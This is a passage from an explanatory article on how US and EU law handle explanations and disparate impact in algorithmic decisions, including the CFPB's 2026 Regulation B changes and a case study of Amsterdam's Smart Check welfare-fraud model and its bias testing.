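In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, advised in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real one.

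The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". It also noted that guidance is generally not binding, which means withdrawing it could not repeal the duty itself.

That duty still applies because the CFPB left the section on refusal notices unchanged when it amended Regulation B in April 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms this. Its publisher, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), is an advocacy group that opposes the amendments. A lender using a neural network must still give specific reasons for a refusal, but the Bureau no longer has a current statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for not doing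 so. In Europe, a court ruling now backs the same principle.

### How the law tests for unequal results

Discrimination law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race or sex and applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more. US lawyers call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to the work.

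In employment cases, the test now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The worker can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less harm, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose an employer's model selects 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. Group B's selection rate is 75 percent of group A's. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of disparate impact, so the employer would probably have to justify the model.

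The first step compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, but the law does not require them to be equal. An employer can defend a gap by giving a good reason for it, so the test avoids much of the mathematical conflict between fairness measures. The search for a less discriminatory model becomes legally important at the third step. If two models predict about equally well and one has a much smaller gap, an employer will find it hard to argue that it needs the other.

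US law also rules out some of the most effective corrections. In 1991 Congress barred employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders from considering either when they assess an applicant. Employers and lenders therefore largely cannot use the separate cut-offs that worked for Rodolfa and colleagues in Johnson County, and have to find one rule that they can apply to everyone.

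"Indirect discrimination" is the European legal term for disparate impact. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive applies to jobs, housing, and goods and services, including loans. EU law covers other attributes less completely. For example, EU equality directives prohibit discrimination based on age, disability and religion at work, but not generally in the sale of services.

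Under a few rules, an opaque decision process counts against the defendant. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, employees could not tell why some of them earned more than others. The Court of Justice held that if women showed that they earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system did not discriminate. The US employment statute has a similar provision. A worker normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the gap, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she can challenge the process as a whole. The employer cannot defeat her claim just by saying that nobody can tell which input was responsible.

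A person claiming discrimination still needs evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that the equality directives gave a rejected job applicant no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. However, a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, has campaigned for Germany's equal treatment law to cover automated decisions explicitly and to let associations sue. It is concerned that the law depends on complaints from individuals, who may not know that an algorithm was involved.

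The AI Act would put more of the burden on the companies that build these systems. They will have to examine the data behind a high-risk system for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap. It allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Data protection law could otherwise stop a company from checking whether its model discriminates.

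### The fight over the effects test

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended the reasoning of *Griggs*, which it called the "effects test", to apply to lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaced that statement with one saying that the Act does not provide for the test. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

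The CFPB concludes that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination, mainly because of the statute's wording. The employment statute prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court relied on both phrases, which describe effects. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes, and has no comparable phrase.

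Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has not always required such a phrase. In a 2015 housing case, it applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which has no such phrase. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. It argues that ECOA's exemptions all concern lenders who openly consider things like age or marital status.

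The legislative history favours the opponents. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA invited courts to look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers this insufficient because Congress voted on the statute's text, not the report. Judges disagree about how much that matters, depending on their view of legal interpretation.

Courts will ultimately decide whether ECOA includes the effects test, a question the Supreme Court has never resolved. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted the test, one of them in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two have assumed it applies without deciding. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but she will have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong. NCLC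 reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule.

The CFPB's policy objection to the test is that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they design their rules and adjust them until the results look balanced. That could mean treating people differently because of race, which the Act forbids. The CFPB also worries that lenders will avoid new methods, including AI models that might extend credit to more people. Opponents noted that the proposal gave no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability. In the final rule, the CFPB relied on its own expertise and on commenters who shared the concern.

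In the earlier example of two about equally accurate lending models, the one with the smaller gap refused 14 more good borrowers from group A. A critic of the test would say that those 14 people lost their loans because the lender wanted a particular racial result. A defender would say that each model applies the same rule to everyone, and that nobody is entitled to the model with the larger gap.

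In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. By that reasoning, a lender can more easily defend choosing between two models before anyone applies than changing the results afterwards. The case for choosing the model with the smaller racial gap is strong when both are equally accurate, and weakens as the lender has to give up more accuracy to narrow the gap.

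The best argument for the effects test is that machine learning can produce discrimination that nobody intended. An investigation of motives would probably have found nothing wrong with the health algorithm that predicted cost, or with the model in Lundberg's simulation that learned a proxy for sex.

The CFPB says a neutral input is still illegal if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group. This would cover a lender that chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but not one whose training program selected the same postcodes because they improved its predictions. The rule is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps using it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that knowing a rule would harm women was not the same as adopting it for that reason. If courts took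 the same approach to lending, a company could lawfully ignore a disparity it knew about.

The new rule also weakens the incentive to look for one. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they have to estimate it from information such as surnames and addresses. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still do this to check their own compliance. It declined to add anything to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

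Many lenders will still have to check for disparities. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home, and the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on it stands. For credit cards and car loans, protection depends more on state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules. A bank could therefore have to justify a racial gap in mortgage approvals in every state, but a similar gap in car loans only in some.

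Colorado has moved in the same direction as the CFPB. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes its requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

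The new law requires companies to disclose information about adverse outcomes, including refusals and materially worse prices. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay it. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the law, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

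### What one duty achieves without the other

Few of these laws ask for both explanations and fair results:

| Law | Explanation for the person affected | Test of results across groups |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for automated decisions | No specific test |
| EU equality directives | No general right | Yes, but the defendant can justify a gap |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, in many cases | Developers must look for bias, but no set measure |
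| ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | Yes, the principal reasons | No |
| US employment discrimination law | No general right | Yes, but the employer can justify a gap |
| Colorado's new law | Yes, for adverse outcomes | No duty to prevent discrimination |

None of these laws requires an interpretable model, and none contains a rule like the one Rudin proposes, which would forbid black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. However, a company that can't explain its black box may have to stop using it.

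Suppose a lender subject only to a duty to give reasons refuses 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. It truthfully tells all 60 that the main reason was length of residence. An applicant whose record shows the wrong moving date can then correct it. But applicants cannot learn from the letters that the lender refuses group B twice as often, or whether recent movers default more. Under an effects test, the lender would have to show that length of residence serves a legitimate business need that a less harmful rule could not meet as well.

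An effects test alone would not help the applicant with the wrong moving date. One mistaken refusal among 200 applications barely changes her group's approval rate, and if the lender approved both groups at the same rate, there would be no gap to investigate. Unless the lender gave a reason for refusing her, she would not know which record to check.

It is also hard to begin a discrimination case without any explanation of the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He did not know how the software had assessed him, so he had to rely on patterns like these when he sued Workday in federal court in California.

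In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not shown grounds to believe that Workday meant to discriminate, but it allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. It also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the law prohibited only intentional discrimination, those claims would have ended in 2024, before anyone had examined how the software treated different groups.

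The reasons given for decisions can help with an effects test if someone collects them. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of applications, including the notices they send, for 25 months in most consumer cases. A regulator could compare how often each group receives a particular reason, then ask the lender to justify the reasons given mostly to one group. Under the AI Act, bias checks are a matter between the developer and regulators, while the person affected gets an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. Article 86 does not require that explanation to include the results of the bias checks.

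## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair and explainable welfare model?

Amsterdam's welfare department tried both to explain its decisions and to test them for unequal results, a combination few laws require. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which applications for welfare benefits the city should investigate. Caseworkers normally make this first selection. Investigators can then request bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

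Rotterdam had an earlier model, built by the consultancy Accenture, which it used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a methodology published by the investigative news organisation Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Reporters later found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

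Amsterdam's inputs looked much less problematic than Rotterdam's, some of which were plainly subjective, such as a person's assertiveness and professional appearance. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that scrutiny of the Rotterdam model's categories could have exposed its biases before anyone used it.

### The design

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so anyone with access to the model could see how each input affected an applicant's score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and any previous benefits. None of them was a protected attribute, and the team also avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged an application as worth investigating if it scored above 0.56.

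When the model flagged an application, staff worked through a checklist of six questions before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025). One was whether the model's three most important data points gave a clear sign that something was wrong. Because staff could disagree with the model, Çapkurt thinks the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions probably did not apply. The application form told people about Smart Check and let them opt out, but nobody did.

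The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
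|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The third measure is the product of the first two, which for Dutch applicants is 0.3458 × 0.3960, or 13.7 percent. The false positive rate is the third measure divided by the share of applications that needed no investigation. Based on the published figures, that share was about 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

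The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants by the second, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the third measure because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the second focused too narrowly on efficiency.

This is a reasonable way to count the harm, but it divides the number of wrong flags by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group. With each group's share of sound applications unchanged, a person with a sound application would have a 28 percent chance of being flagged if she was Dutch and a 37 percent chance if she was not.

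### The correction

By the city's measure, the original model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

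The team tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data so that nationality and the label were no longer correlated. Suppose 47 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled worth investigating, or 53.5 percent overall. The standard method weights each of those Western cases by 53.5/47 = 1.14 and each of those non-Western cases by 53.5/60 = 0.89. It lowers the weights of the other Western cases and raises those of the other non-Western cases. Scoring a new application doesn't require the applicant's nationality.

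The reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. It had not checked how the model treated parents, and Lighthouse found that their disadvantage in false positive rates grew after the reweighting.

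The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That claim is too strong. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot be equal by every measure, but a model with gaps on all of them can still improve on all of them. Two invented changes to the original Smart Check show this. The table gives the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in percentage points:

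| Measure | Original model | After cancelling a quarter of non-Dutch flags at random | After improving predictions for Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 | 15.6 |

Cancelling flags at random narrows three gaps and leaves the other unchanged. It would be a bad policy because it discards correct flags along with wrong ones and treats people differently by nationality, but it disproves the claim. In the last column, the model correctly flags 41 more problem cases per 1,000 Dutch applicants and makes 13 more wrong flags, and every gap narrows. Better data might make this improvement possible.

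### The live pilot

Smart Check began scoring new applications in 2023. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August, while openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says it began in April. Çapkurt, citing the city's evaluation, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26 percent).

The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, and according to Lighthouse, they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

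The city gives a more favourable account, saying that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than caseworkers had, and openresearch.amsterdam adds that false positives fell. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Her commission was one of the bodies that had approved Smart Check, but her objection is sound, because the city's caseworkers could not meet that standard either.

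### Why the results changed

The cut-off probably explains much of the rise in investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases are problems gives scores that are too high for a population with few problems. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If the real rate was 7 percent instead of 50, and nothing else differed, those odds should be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives a probability of about 9 percent. The 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged, so it is only a rough guide to the real rate. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. That would not necessarily have removed the bias, since a higher cut-off can eliminate more wrong flags in one group than in another.

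The change in population may also have affected the bias. The published figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones in the test data deserved investigation. If ordinary applications contained far fewer problems, equal results on the test data were a poor guide to results in the pilot.

Past investigations also provide outcomes only for people someone chose to investigate. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, written for the non-profit Algorithm Audit, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) recommend combining profiling with random selection to avoid tunnel vision and feedback loops. Their advice concerned Rotterdam's model, but it applies equally to Smart Check.

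The labels are another possible cause. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) warns that models trained on caseworkers' judgments can reproduce their prejudices. She cites an audit of Dutch student grants that found staff had selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. Reweighting can balance such labels between groups, but it cannot identify which are wrong.

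People also had to judge which of Smart Check's flags were wrong. In the earlier test, experts re-examined flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants, while in the pilot, staff used the checklist and their decisions affected real applicants. If the experts and staff applied different standards, the measured bias could have changed without any change in how the model treated people.

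Chance could also account for some of the reversal. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 percent difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged, or 14.2 percent of the women and 11.6 percent of the men. That gap of 2.6 points is within the margin of error of 3.3 points, so the pilot had too few cases to show whether the model was biased against women. The city's earlier success may have been partly luck for the same reason.

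### What people could learn by reading it

Smart Check's openness influenced its design. In late 2021 the team presented it to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives. The council objected to specific inputs, including year of birth, and the team removed age and reduced the number of inputs. Reporters who later obtained the model could enter a fictional applicant's details and see the resulting score.

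However, people can see which inputs a model uses and still disagree about whether using them is fair. The Participation Council considered the use of age discriminatory, while El Aazani and colleagues list age among the acceptable inputs for selecting welfare recipients. El Aazani and colleagues also judged XGBoost, the method behind Rotterdam's model, too complex to explain properly. Amsterdam avoided that problem by choosing a readable model.

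But the city discovered Smart Check's bias by comparing results for people of different nationalities, not by reading the model. Nobody could have predicted the reversal just by reading the reweighted model either, because it was as readable when it did well on the test data as when it did badly in the pilot.

### How outsiders checked the model

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters its records on individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind, to the organisation's knowledge. The city supplied confusion matrices for applicants divided in eight ways, such as by gender or citizenship. The matrices covered the training, test and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting.

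This arrangement protects privacy, but auditors have to trust the institution they are auditing. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but it found that the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. It also found that some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding error, although the overall findings were the same.

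Totals for one characteristic at a time also cannot show how the model treated people with a particular combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall while discriminating against migrant women. Testing for this would have required totals for combined groups, which might have been too small for reliable results.

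Even this much access is unusual. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that journalists spent nearly two years obtaining Rotterdam's model, its code and its training data. They got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts. US agencies often refuse such requests, saying that a private company's model is a trade secret. Some gave the non-profit Electronic Privacy Information Center copies of contracts that required validation tests of a fraud-detection system, but refused to release the results.

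The Dutch government runs a public register of algorithms, but a register entry does not replace an audit. Smart Check's entry, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes its data sources and the human checks. It also still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. Agencies can leave some models out of the register, in whole or in part, if publishing them would help people evade detection. According to a government paper to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, agencies must be able to justify any omission.

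### Whether the city should have built it

The Participation Council called for an end to Smart Check in March 2022, long before the pilot. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent, so at least 361 of the 408 flagged applications, or 88 percent, would not have been. Flagging them may still have been useful, because the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people with debts if nobody corrects them early.

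Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city had also found biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed and said the council had always thought the old process was discriminatory. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

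Berkers makes a strong case for judging the model against the process it would replace. To do this properly, the city could have randomly assigned applications to the model or to caseworkers, then had the same experts check a sample of flagged and unflagged applications. The experts would have needed to do this without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had screened each application.

Some objections would have remained even after a favourable result. De Zwart argued that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also questioned whether it was legitimate to predict people's actions from their past behaviour. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, complained that officials had informed the council about the project instead of asking it to decide. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000,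 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

Whether such a model is justified depends partly on what happens to the people it flags. El Aazani and colleagues would allow profiling under strict conditions, with more freedom if it is used to help people rather than investigate them. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has asked why the city doesn't build a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Someone wrongly flagged by that model might receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.
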